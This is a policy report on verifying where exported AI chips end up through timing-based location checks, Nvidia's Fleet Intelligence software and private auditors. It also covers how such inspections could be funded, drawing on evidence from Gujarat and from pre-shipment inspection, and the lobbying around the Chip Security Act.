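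These safeguards show that the picture is real, but they would not have helped much against the fraud that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, where a genuine video would have shown rows of convincing dummies. A remote auditor has to ask the employee to log in to the machine and show that it runs, and then trust what appears on the screen.

### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification does not require anyone on site. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the time the reply takes puts a limit on how far away the chip can be.

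IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank where Grunewald works, rejects satellite positioning for checking where chips are, although it looks simpler than a delay-based check. Researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and real signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre.

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number that it has never used before.
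2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. This is attestation. The landmark checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, so a different machine can't answer in the chip's place. Because the number is new, nobody can replay an old answer.
3. The landmark records the time *t* between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

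The signal has to travel out and back, so the distance limit is

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the signal's speed. In optical fibre it is about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

The chip may well be much closer than *d*, because indirect cables, queues at busy routers and the time the chip takes to sign all add to *t*. Ordinary faults can't make the chip look nearer than it is, because they can't make a signal travel faster than light does in glass. An owner who slows the replies on purpose only widens the circle of places where the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a chip that could be anywhere on Earth is itself suspicious.

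A quick reply can therefore rule out that a chip is in a distant country, but a slow reply can't prove that it is there. IAPS illustrates this with real network timings for a landmark in Osaka. Messages between Osaka and a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds each way, which means the data centre could be at most 933 km from the landmark. The actual distance is about 400 km. A circle with a 933 km radius around Osaka includes part of North Korea but not China, so a chip with that delay passes. If the Japanese buyer had resold the chip to Shanghai, the delay would have been 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 km. That circle covers both Shanghai and all of Japan, so the delay would be a reason to inspect the chip's location but not proof that it was in China.

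The time limit for a reply depends on the distance from the landmark to the nearest forbidden territory. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within about 19 milliseconds must be outside China. In Bangkok, just over 800 km from Yunnan, the limit is 8 milliseconds. In Taipei, about 160 km from the mainland, it is 1.6 milliseconds, which leaves hardly any room for ordinary delay. The method suits Singapore and southern Malaysia well, and many of the smuggling allegations concern companies there.

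### Slow connections and false alarms

Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. It also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, about as long as the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times farther away. Timing from a landmark in Seoul would not be enough to distinguish a chip in Shanghai from one in Bratislava. Confirming that a chip is where it is supposed to be therefore requires a landmark close to it.

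A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, since no signal can travel faster. The 10-millisecond reply would then mean the chip could be up to 1,500 km away. But IAPS tried this with real timings and estimated that the check would often fail to confirm chips that were where they should be, perhaps more than half the time. BIS would then learn very little from an alarm.

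A note informed by interviews with seven professors, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes several remedies. Each landmark would time about 20 replies and keep the fastest, since it contains the least queueing delay. Officials would flag a chip only if suspicious readings continued over hours or days. Landmarks would also time messages to one another to estimate how far a signal travels in a given time on local networks. This shrinks the circles a good deal, but it makes the limit statistical. The note sets the limit so that about 95% of observed messages fall within it, so a small share of chips whose reported location is true will break it.

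More landmarks also help, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. The note cites research that located machines to within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States with 450. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), researchers timed a cloud GPU server from public measurement points and got replies from 169 of them. They tested each candidate location by how far it fell outside any one circle. One measurement point reported a round trip of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered address, so its operator had apparently registered the wrong place. The method discarded that point because it disagreed with the rest. With only two or three landmarks, one wrong address could have spoiled the result.

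### Cost and readiness

Researchers have already made a rudimentary version of location verification work on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers rented from Google, which suggests that a landmark network could start without new buildings. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres. Google's task is easier because it owns the chips, so it doesn't have to guard against an owner who hides their location.

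Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the low-level software inside the chip, would cost under $1 million to develop. They estimate that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. IAPS's 2024 estimate was much lower, at less than $1 million to set up a network and run it for several years. It assumed a few dozen cheaper servers and the easier task of showing that a chip isn't in a forbidden country, and IAPS called its server costs "extremely tentative". At $12.5 million a year, the landmarks would cost about 62 cents a year for each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

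Estimates of how long ping-based tracking would take to develop also differ. In 2025 Scher and Thiergart estimated that it was two to four years away and called it relatively imprecise. Avellar and Grunewald include it among the methods that could be working in about a year. Nvidia released its own software to all customers in May 2026, which supports the shorter estimate, at least for a voluntary version.

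### Chips that don't answer, and answers that can't be trusted

A chip can't reply while it is switched off, in a crate or on an aeroplane, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that the method wouldn't detect diversion in transit. If it had been running at Megaspeed, the missing GPUs would not have replied, wherever they were. Requiring owners to bring every chip online within, say, six months of delivery would help, because BIS would have a reason to visit if a chip missed the deadline. BIS would need a registry to know which chips were late.

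Someone could also defeat the check by controlling a landmark and falsifying the times it records, or by obtaining a chip's secret key and using it to respond from another location. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is stored on the chip itself and is difficult to remove without highly specialised tools. But Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand an expert attacker with physical access to the chip (Tee and Happel, 2026, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*), and a smuggler would have that access.

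Tee and Happel propose to identify each chip by its small manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the many processors inside a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. The maker would record each chip's results before sale, and a landmark would later have the chip reproduce one of them. In a test on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

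The idea is a long way from use. Telling 24 chips apart is weak evidence that the method could tell millions apart, and Tee and Happel have yet to test whether the fingerprint survives transport or a change of temperature. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation in that time is 29 milliseconds, which the distance formula converts to 2,900 km. That error is too large for a landmark to establish whether a chip is in China. A usable version would have to run far faster or take almost exactly the same time on every run, and it would have to prevent anyone from speeding it up.

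IAPS accepts that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably evade delay-based checks, and compares the checks to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail but not the cleverest senders. The comparison seems fair for small dealers, but less so for a government determined to hide a few thousand chips.

### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald rated each method in 2026. The costs below are their descriptions, since they priced only the delay-based check.

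| Method | Cost | Access to the owner's premises or data | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High, mostly labour | Invasive | High |
| Fixed cameras | Lower | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium |
| Directed video walkthrough | Lower | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Delay-based check | Low at scale | Not invasive | High |

The paper describes the ratings as its authors' own judgement, which nobody has tested. "High" means that a method is difficult to evade for everyone from small brokers to well-funded, state-linked buyers. "Medium" means that a sophisticated actor has ways round it. The delay-based check looks closer to medium, since the paper lists several ways to deceive it. The high rating for visits assumes that inspectors test the machines, which the inspectors in the Super Micro case allegedly did not do.

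The methods work better together. Avellar and Grunewald would run delay-based checks continuously, use video to follow up, and save visits for risky exports or unexplained readings. Inspectors can check boxed chips that a landmark can't reach, while the landmark provides coverage between visits. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, told Reuters that BIS has "no idea" which chips to investigate once they are overseas. Delay-based checks would at least let it separate the chips that have almost certainly stayed put from those that deserve a visit.

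### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had said publicly that it couldn't track its products after sale, but in December 2025 news emerged that it had built software to do so. TRT World reported that Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately. It would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. It would appear first on Blackwell chips, and customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way for data centres to monitor the health of their machines. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs) concluded that an optional tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline it.

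The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers install a program that reads data from their GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the chips in the Hao Global case. The hardware isn't the reason Hopper is left out, because Intel (2026) already sells attestation for the H100, and the research prototype ran on one.

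Nvidia made enrolment compulsory in steps. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Everyone else could still refuse, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could show BIS auditors which chips they had and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* noted that Huang was due before Congress that week.

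Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its staff would also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Those GPUs are about half a percent of Epoch AI's count of the world's frontier AI chips, and fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia didn't disclose how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties it would apply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It also didn't give a starting date or explain how it would verify locations during an audit.

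Coverage matters because the most useful signal is a chip's failure to report. Suppose a region has a million chips and smugglers have moved 50,000 of them to China, where they don't report. If a tenth of the honest chips are enrolled, 905,000 chips don't report, and only one in 18 of those is smuggled. If 99% of the honest chips are enrolled, 59,500 don't report, and 84% of those are smuggled. A voluntary or partial scheme therefore gives an investigator almost no useful leads, while a nearly complete one gives a list of suspect chips. Requiring only neoclouds to enrol would also miss shell companies that pretend to buy servers for their own use.

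### Security and privacy objections

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025), by a government relations strategist, argues that cheats can route location checks through proxy networks or switch them off, leaving honest companies to bear the cost. Proxies don't defeat checks based on signal travel time, because the added delay makes a chip look farther away and so can't make a chip held elsewhere appear to be in Singapore. Switching the check off works only while enough honest owners also leave it off. The objection is strong against Fleet Intelligence as it stood in December 2026, but weak against a check that every exported chip had to pass.

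The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries more about security. American military, government and hospital systems use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism could use it to locate or break into those systems. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, replies that a software update to the chips' existing functions adds no new hardware weakness. That is probably right about the hardware, but new software and new connections can still have flaws. According to the note based on the professors' interviews, owners would also have to adjust their firewalls, which normally block the messages that landmarks send. This would be a small but real burden for a bank or a hospital. Exempting chips that never leave the United States would remove much of the danger to American systems, and export enforcement does not need to locate those chips.

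Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that a delay-based check reveals only a rough location and "nothing about what's going on inside the chip." That is less true of Fleet Intelligence, which also collects how busy each GPU is, its power draw and its memory traffic, according to Converge Digest. None of this exposes a customer's files, but Nvidia could still learn a good deal about how heavily a cloud company uses its GPUs, which a company that competes with Nvidia's other customers might prefer to keep private. Nvidia has published the program's code so that operators can see what it sends. A regulator who wanted only location could ask for a version that sends nothing else.

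The Center also fears a kill switch, which would disable chips remotely, and cites the Clipper chip. The US National Security Agency developed this encryption chip in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages, and a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the following year. The comparison is loose, because signing a random number gives nobody access to a customer's work. Fleet Intelligence also can't switch off a GPU. But the fear has some basis, because IAPS's own report discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody can verify, and Representative Bill Foster has proposed that unlicensed chips should not start. Advocates who want customers to accept location checks would do well to keep them separate from any such plan, so that a false alarm would send an inspector to an honest owner rather than disable the owner's machines.

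China's top cybersecurity regulator has raised the same suspicion, questioning Nvidia over whether location features could give the United States a backdoor into Chinese systems. Nvidia denied it and published a statement that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer notes that delay-based checks need neither, but that Nvidia treats the two worries as one problem, a loss of trust among foreign customers. Technical reassurance may not be enough, since a Chinese data centre would still be sending regular signed messages to servers run by an American company. Beijing could tell Chinese buyers of licensed H200s to block these messages, and BIS would then have to rely on the exporter's paperwork again. Authorities in Malaysia or Singapore have less reason to object, though they too might prefer to run the landmarks themselves.

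## Who pays the inspectors

Site visits, border searches and landmark servers cost money every year, and whoever provides it has some hold over the inspectors. In an experiment in India, false pollution reports fell by 80% under a scheme that stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. This is good evidence that inspectors can be paid without becoming dependent on the firms they check. The case is weaker for AI chips, because the most developed proposal would have chip buyers hire their own inspectors.

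### Four sources of money

A government can pay inspectors out of general taxes, using money the legislature approves each year. It can charge regulated firms a user fee for a service such as an application or an inspection. It can require traders to hire private auditors and pay them directly. It can also put a levy or tariff on the goods and spend the proceeds on checking them.

| Source | Who can cut it off | What it rewards |
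|---|---|---|
| Annual vote of taxes | The legislature, in any year | Keeping legislators satisfied |
| User fee | The legislature, or the payers if they stop applying or travelling | Handling more applications or traffic |
| Auditor hired by the trader | The trader, by hiring someone else | Reports that keep the client |
| Levy or tariff on the goods | The legislature, or a fall in sales | Higher sales |

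BIS depends on Congress to approve its funding each year. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald expect it to remain short of resources even if it gets the whole amount. The advantage of this arrangement is that Nvidia doesn't pay for the bureau. But the funding doesn't rise automatically with the number of chips, so BIS has to compete for it every year against the rest of the federal budget.

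### Fees for applications and inspections

Congress ruled out the simplest user fee in 2018. The licensing section of the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* bars BIS from charging a fee to submit, process or consider a licence application. The ban also covers any "other authorization or other request" made under the export regulations, so BIS probably couldn't charge private auditors for accreditation either. Congress doesn't object to such fees in general, since the arms-export chapter of the U.S. Code (2012) requires arms brokers to register with the government and pay a fee.

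Lifting the ban on application fees wouldn't raise much money. BIS expected about 100 applications a year under its H200 rule, so charging $100,000 for each would raise about $10 million, or about 2% of the $450 million budget request. An agency that depended on such fees would also have a reason to keep applicants hopeful, because exporters who expect a refusal stop applying.

Fee income also rises and falls with traffic, which may not match the amount of inspection work. The United States pays for much of its agricultural inspection with fees on arriving air passengers, aircraft, ships, lorries and railway wagons. In 2020 the pandemic stopped most international air travel and, with it, most of the passenger fees, but inspectors still had to check arriving food and timber for pests. Congress covered the gap with tax money that December.

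A fee on each new chip would have the same weakness. Suppose 20 million chips are in service and owners normally buy 5 million more a year. If sales halve, so does the fee income, but by the end of the year inspectors have 22.5 million chips to watch, less any that owners have retired. A monitoring agency would need its money most in the years after a boom, when buyers already had plenty of chips and ordered few new ones.

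### The proposal for export auditors

Private auditors would avoid both the fee ban and the annual vote. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* summarises a working paper he wrote with Onni Aarne for IAPS. BIS could make an auditor a condition of certain export licences, or it could exempt some exports from the licence requirement if the importer used an approved auditor.

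The importer would hire and pay the auditor. BIS would accredit the auditing firm and approve its plan for checking the goods, and the firm would report any evidence of a violation to BIS. For AI chips, auditors would mainly make random site visits, though they could also develop cheaper methods. Grunewald suggests that the big accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and start-ups could all compete for the work.

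Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of their purchase price, at roughly $3,000 per inspection. Covering all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count would take about 17,000 inspections and $50 million a year. BIS now makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled exports. He thinks a team of 6 to 14 people at the bureau could run the programme.

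The estimate assumes that most chips are in large sites and that auditors visit those sites more often than small ones. At seventy inspections a month, auditors would make 420 in six months. If a million chips were instead spread evenly over 5,000 small sites, those inspections would leave more than nine-tenths of the sites unvisited. The scheme would therefore work better against a fraud like the one alleged at Super Micro than against dealers who move a few hundred chips each.

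The only penalty for auditors in Grunewald's summary is one that BIS could impose on a firm that failed to carry out its approved plan. An auditor that followed its plan but was fooled by a room of dummy servers would have broken no rule. It would be embarrassed, and BIS might decline to renew its accreditation, but it would keep its fee and probably its client.

The importer also has reason to prefer a lenient audit. Under the licence exception, a buyer can get chips without waiting for BIS by hiring an approved auditor, and an adverse report would put that at risk. The buyer can therefore look for an accredited firm that charges little and asks few questions. Honest buyers might care only about price, but price competition alone can also make audits less reliable, as Gujarat's regulators found.

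### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court foresaw the conflict of interest in having factories hire their own auditors, so the scheme included safeguards. The board had to recertify audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

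These safeguards failed. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the experiment's funder, gives the price of an audit report as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $210 to $320), according to auditors and plants. It estimates that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, with textile plants, most of the sample, near the top of that range. At the prices factories paid, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. Several of the auditors the board rated most highly had scaled back or closed their audit businesses because accurate reports weren't profitable.

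The same researchers ran an experiment with the board in 2009 and 2010, using all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new scheme and left the others to hire auditors as before. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the journal version, describes four changes.

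1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year. This covered proper measurements and left a modest profit.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate 35,000.

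Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, judging by the repeat measurements. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports a larger gap for airborne particles, with 59% of plants over the limit but only 7% reported as such in ordinary audits. The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both schemes at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest people.

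Average pollution at plants in the new scheme also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings, so accurate reports put these plants at the greatest risk.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A second trial suggests that more visits alone achieve little. The researchers raised government inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution didn't fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because the threat of punishment was still several steps removed from the inspection.

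The board adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), its leaders approved the new rules in 2012, but the High Court didn't agree until 2015. The board then introduced random assignment and fixed fees, but by 2019 it still hadn't hired anyone to repeat the measurements on site. Officials gave no reason. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of the existing auditors, may be why.

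### Applying the Gujarat scheme to chips

Under a similar scheme for AI chips, importers would pay into a common fund, BIS would choose the auditor, and a different firm would repeat a fifth of the inspections. At Grunewald's prices, the repeat inspections would raise the cost from $2.5 million to $3 million a year per million chips, still tiny compared with the price of the chips. The fee ban is a bigger obstacle, because if BIS made payment into the fund a condition of a licence, exporters could argue that it was a forbidden charge. BIS would probably need Congress to change the law.

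Accuracy bonuses would also work less well than in Gujarat, where so many factories broke the limits that a second measurement often exposed a dishonest auditor. Most data centres presumably have the chips they declared, so an auditor who reported every chip present without visiting would nearly always be right. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical remedy, in which an employer secretly changes what an inspector should find and checks whether the inspector reports it. BIS could ask a cooperative data centre to replace a few working servers with dummies before an audit. Firms that missed the dummies could lose their accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to look harder than their plans require.

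The random assignment of inspectors also needs protection from manipulation. *Corruption in Customs* (2021) examines Madagascar's main port, where import declarations are supposed to be assigned to inspectors at random. Declarations that were not assigned randomly had a higher risk of tax evasion, but inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. When a third party took over the assignments, a new kind of manipulation appeared. BIS could let outside statisticians test whether its own assignments are random, without publishing the importers' names.

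### Governments that hired their own inspectors

Many importing governments have hired private inspectors themselves. In pre-shipment inspection, a company examines goods in the exporting country, checks their value and tariff classification, and reports to the importing government. The aim is to stop importers from understating the customs duty they owe, sometimes with the help of corrupt customs officers. *Integrity for Hire* (Yang 2008) traces the practice to 1985, when the Geneva company SGS began inspecting goods for Indonesia. By the end of 2000, 50 countries had tried it. The other main inspection companies were Bureau Veritas, Cotecna and Inchcape. SGS and Bureau Veritas are also candidates for Grunewald's chip audits.

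The companies typically charged about 1% of the value of the goods they inspected, with a minimum of around $250 per shipment. The importing government usually paid, though importers did in some countries. At that rate, inspecting a $270,000 AI server would cost $2,700, nearly as much as one of Grunewald's site inspections. A company that charges by value earns more when trade grows or when it values the goods more highly. That suits a finance ministry that wants to collect more duty, but it gives the company no particular reason to look for diversion.

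Yang found that import duty revenue rose by 15–30% in the first five years of a programme, and that the typical gain was 2.6 times the cost. Other tax revenue hardly changed, so a general improvement in tax collection is an unlikely explanation. The result also held within periods when a country kept the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs. However, customs officers still collected the duty in nearly every country, so governments gained little from the inspection reports unless they used them.

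In *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga estimated that inspection increased under-invoicing (declaring goods at less than their true value) in Argentina and Indonesia but reduced it in the Philippines. The evidence for Indonesia is fragile, because an earlier version of the paper found no significant effect there. Their theoretical model allows for either outcome, because inspection changes the incentives for importers and customs officers to collude.

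Even the success in the Philippines may have been smaller than it looked. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) describes how the government paid for inspections of goods from nine Asian countries but at first exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers split or undervalued their shipments to qualify. In 1990 the government lowered the threshold to $2,500 and then to $500. Evasion through small shipments fell, but importers began sending more goods through export-processing zones, which were exempt from duty. The shift amounted to 2.7% of all imports from those countries, and Yang couldn't rule out that total evasion stayed the same.

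He explains the shift with a simple model. An importer who owes duty *D* chooses what share *s* of it to evade. He saves *sD*, bears a risk that grows with the square of the share, *cs*², and pays a fixed cost *F* to set up the method, perhaps by creating a front company. His profit is

*sD* − *cs*² − *F*

This is highest when *s* = *D* / 2*c*, where it equals *D*² / 4*c* − *F*. Tighter enforcement against one method raises that method's *c*.

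Suppose the usual method has a *c* of $1 million and no fixed cost, while a second method has a *c* of $800,000 and a fixed cost of $100,000. An importer who owes $1 million uses the usual method, evades half his duty and makes $250,000, because the second would earn him $212,500. If inspections double the usual method's *c*, its profit falls to $125,000, so he switches to the second method and evades 62.5% of his duty. An importer who owes $500,000 can't recover the fixed cost, so he stays with the usual method and evades 12.5% of his duty instead of 25%.

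Chip buyers could react the same way. Strict audits of data centres in Malaysia might make small dealers cut back, but a large Chinese company might pay the set-up cost of splitting its rentals among unrelated providers.

### The Pakistan contracts

Inspectors hired by the government don't depend on importers, but they do depend on whoever awards the contract. In September 1994 Pakistan gave an inspection contract to SGS and Cotecna, which SGS had bought. According to an order by Daniel Devaud, an investigating magistrate in Geneva, published in Dawn (2003), Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto made the decision over the customs service's opposition. The order also says that the two companies agreed to commissions of 6% of what Pakistan paid them, for the benefit of Bhutto and her husband, Asif Ali Zardari.

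Devaud found the couple guilty of laundering about $12 million. He gave them suspended six-month sentences and ordered them to repay the money, according to Dawn's *Swiss judge convicts Benazir, Asif* (2003). Both denied the charges and called them politically motivated.

No conviction of Bhutto or Zardari survived. A Pakistani court convicted them in 1999, but the Supreme Court quashed that verdict two years later and ordered a retrial, as Swissinfo's *Bhutto faces retrial for corruption involving Swiss firms* reported. They could appeal the Swiss order, and in August 2008 Geneva's chief prosecutor dropped the case against Zardari, citing insufficient evidence after Pakistan had dropped its own charges, according to JURIST's *Swiss drop money-laundering charges against Pakistan presidential candidate* (2008). In November 2015 a Pakistani anti-corruption court acquitted Zardari. AGI's *Pakistan*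 (2015) reports that the court thought prosecutors had not provided solid evidence.

The case therefore doesn't establish bribery, but it does show how much an inspection company can depend on one client. Pakistan announced in December 1996 that it would end the contract the following March. IISD's *SGS v. Pakistan* (2018) describes how SGS sued in Switzerland over the termination and its unpaid invoices, lost, and then took Pakistan to international arbitration. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, records that SGS claimed $112.3 million and that the proceedings ended in May 2004 without a decision on liability. An inspection firm working for BIS could expect better treatment from American courts, but it would still know that it might lose the next contract if it wrote a critical report about a politically favoured importer.

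### A levy on chip sales

Congress could fund monitoring by charging chip designers a small percentage of their sales, so that the money wouldn't depend on any particular buyer. This levy would be easy to collect because Nvidia and AMD sell most of the chips.

Grunewald's cost figures imply a price of about $50,000 per chip, since $2.5 million is 0.005% of $50 billion. The table uses that price to show the levy that would raise $450 million, the entire BIS request for fiscal 2027.

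| Chips sold in a year | Value of sales | Levy needed | Charge per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 billion | 0.9% | $450 |
| 2 million | $100 billion | 0.45% | $225 |
| 5 million | $250 billion | 0.18% | $90 |
| 10 million | $500 billion | 0.09% | $45 |

At the $34,000 per GPU implied by Megaspeed's reported imports, the percentages would be nearly one and a half times as high. Either way, the levy would be far smaller than the 25% tariff on H200s bound for China, whose proceeds go to the Treasury. The $450 million is also a generous figure, because it would pay for all of the bureau's work, including controls on goods unrelated to AI.

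If the bureau kept the proceeds of a levy on chip sales, it could come to depend on the sales it is supposed to restrict. With a 0.45% levy and an assumed price of $20,000 per chip, refusing licences for the 879,868 chips it approved for China by May 2026 would have cost the bureau about $79 million, more than a sixth of its budget. Officials might well have refused anyway, but they would have had to explain the shortfall.

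Congress could reduce that pressure by putting the money in a fund and fixing the bureau's annual share several years ahead. If the fund held a year's budget in reserve and sales fell by half, the bureau could keep spending $450 million a year for two more years. A bad year for Nvidia would no longer reduce the number of inspectors, but the bureau would still depend partly on the annual vote, because Congress could take money from the fund or reduce the share.

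Because the Constitution bans export taxes, Congress would have to base a levy on designers' business as a whole, and designers might still challenge the part that came from foreign sales. A levy that paid only for chip audits would be easier to defend, since it could be very small. At Grunewald's prices, with a fifth of the inspections repeated, five years of audits would cost about $15 per chip. Designers could pay that once, at the first sale, and BIS could use the money to hire and assign auditors without charging licence applicants a fee.

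## How chip companies and other incumbents have resisted or taken over monitoring

Incumbents are established firms or bodies whose sales, costs or authority a monitoring scheme would affect. Firms that would have to pay a levy or admit auditors can also lobby the legislators who write the rules. They can defeat a bill, weaken it, or delay it by arguing that the technology doesn't work. They can also do the monitoring themselves, on their own terms. Nvidia led the campaign that defeated one chip bill in 2025, but in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act, the main bill on monitoring, into the annual defence package. By then its sponsors had softened it considerably, and their June 2026 text doesn't settle who would run the checks.

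### Defeating the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before a seller could send them to China, but it would not have tracked any chips. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, championed it, and the Senate put it in its version of that year's defence bill. Eastland reports that Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, with the White House's backing, to remove it. The final bill did not include it.

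Banks told Jensen Huang at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. He also reminded Huang of having called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he didn't recall the remark, which he had made to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier, and that he didn't know the bill's details.

Banks's figure is hard to check. Companies file quarterly lobbying reports with Congress, but each report gives one total for all of a company's lobbying and doesn't divide the money among the bills it lists. A yearly total near $5 million would make his claim plausible but wouldn't show that Nvidia spent it all on this bill. The reports also name the lobbyists, so his claim about dozens of them would be easier to check.

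If the $5 million figure is right, the campaign cost less than Nvidia made in five hours from selling less advanced chips to China. Those sales brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, or about $1.1 million an hour. The access that came with White House support was probably worth more than the money.

The defence bill also makes this kind of lobbying easier. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so sponsors try to attach their own measures to it. House and Senate leaders settle the final text in private, and several people have to agree to each addition. In 2026 the last of them was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. A company that wants to stop a measure may need to persuade only one of these people, and nobody has to vote against the measure in public.

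The Chip Security Act got through the same process a year later, probably because the politics had changed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it a week after the court unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-leads the bill, said the Megaspeed scandal had increased his colleagues' support, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The administration still hadn't taken a public position in July, according to a news item reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The item also reported significant tech industry opposition to all three chip bills then headed for the defence package.

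That opposition may explain the concessions in the other two bills. The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's successor to GAIN AI, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells for 18 months, down from two years. An earlier version of the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing certain equipment in China. The bill would now require them to get permission.

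### How the Chip Security Act changed

Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the act in the House on 15 May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Huizenga offered another version as an amendment in June.

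The table compares the bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) with the June version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). "The secretary" means the secretary of commerce, whose department includes BIS.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved mechanism, including site audits, attestations by a trusted company, or timed signals to a server |
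| Deadline after the bill becomes law | 180 days | One year, after a study and a proposed rule |
| Reporting a diverted chip | Licence holders must report credible information promptly | The final rule "may" require reports of failed checks |
| Stronger mechanisms later | The secretary must require any that he judges appropriate | The secretary may require them |
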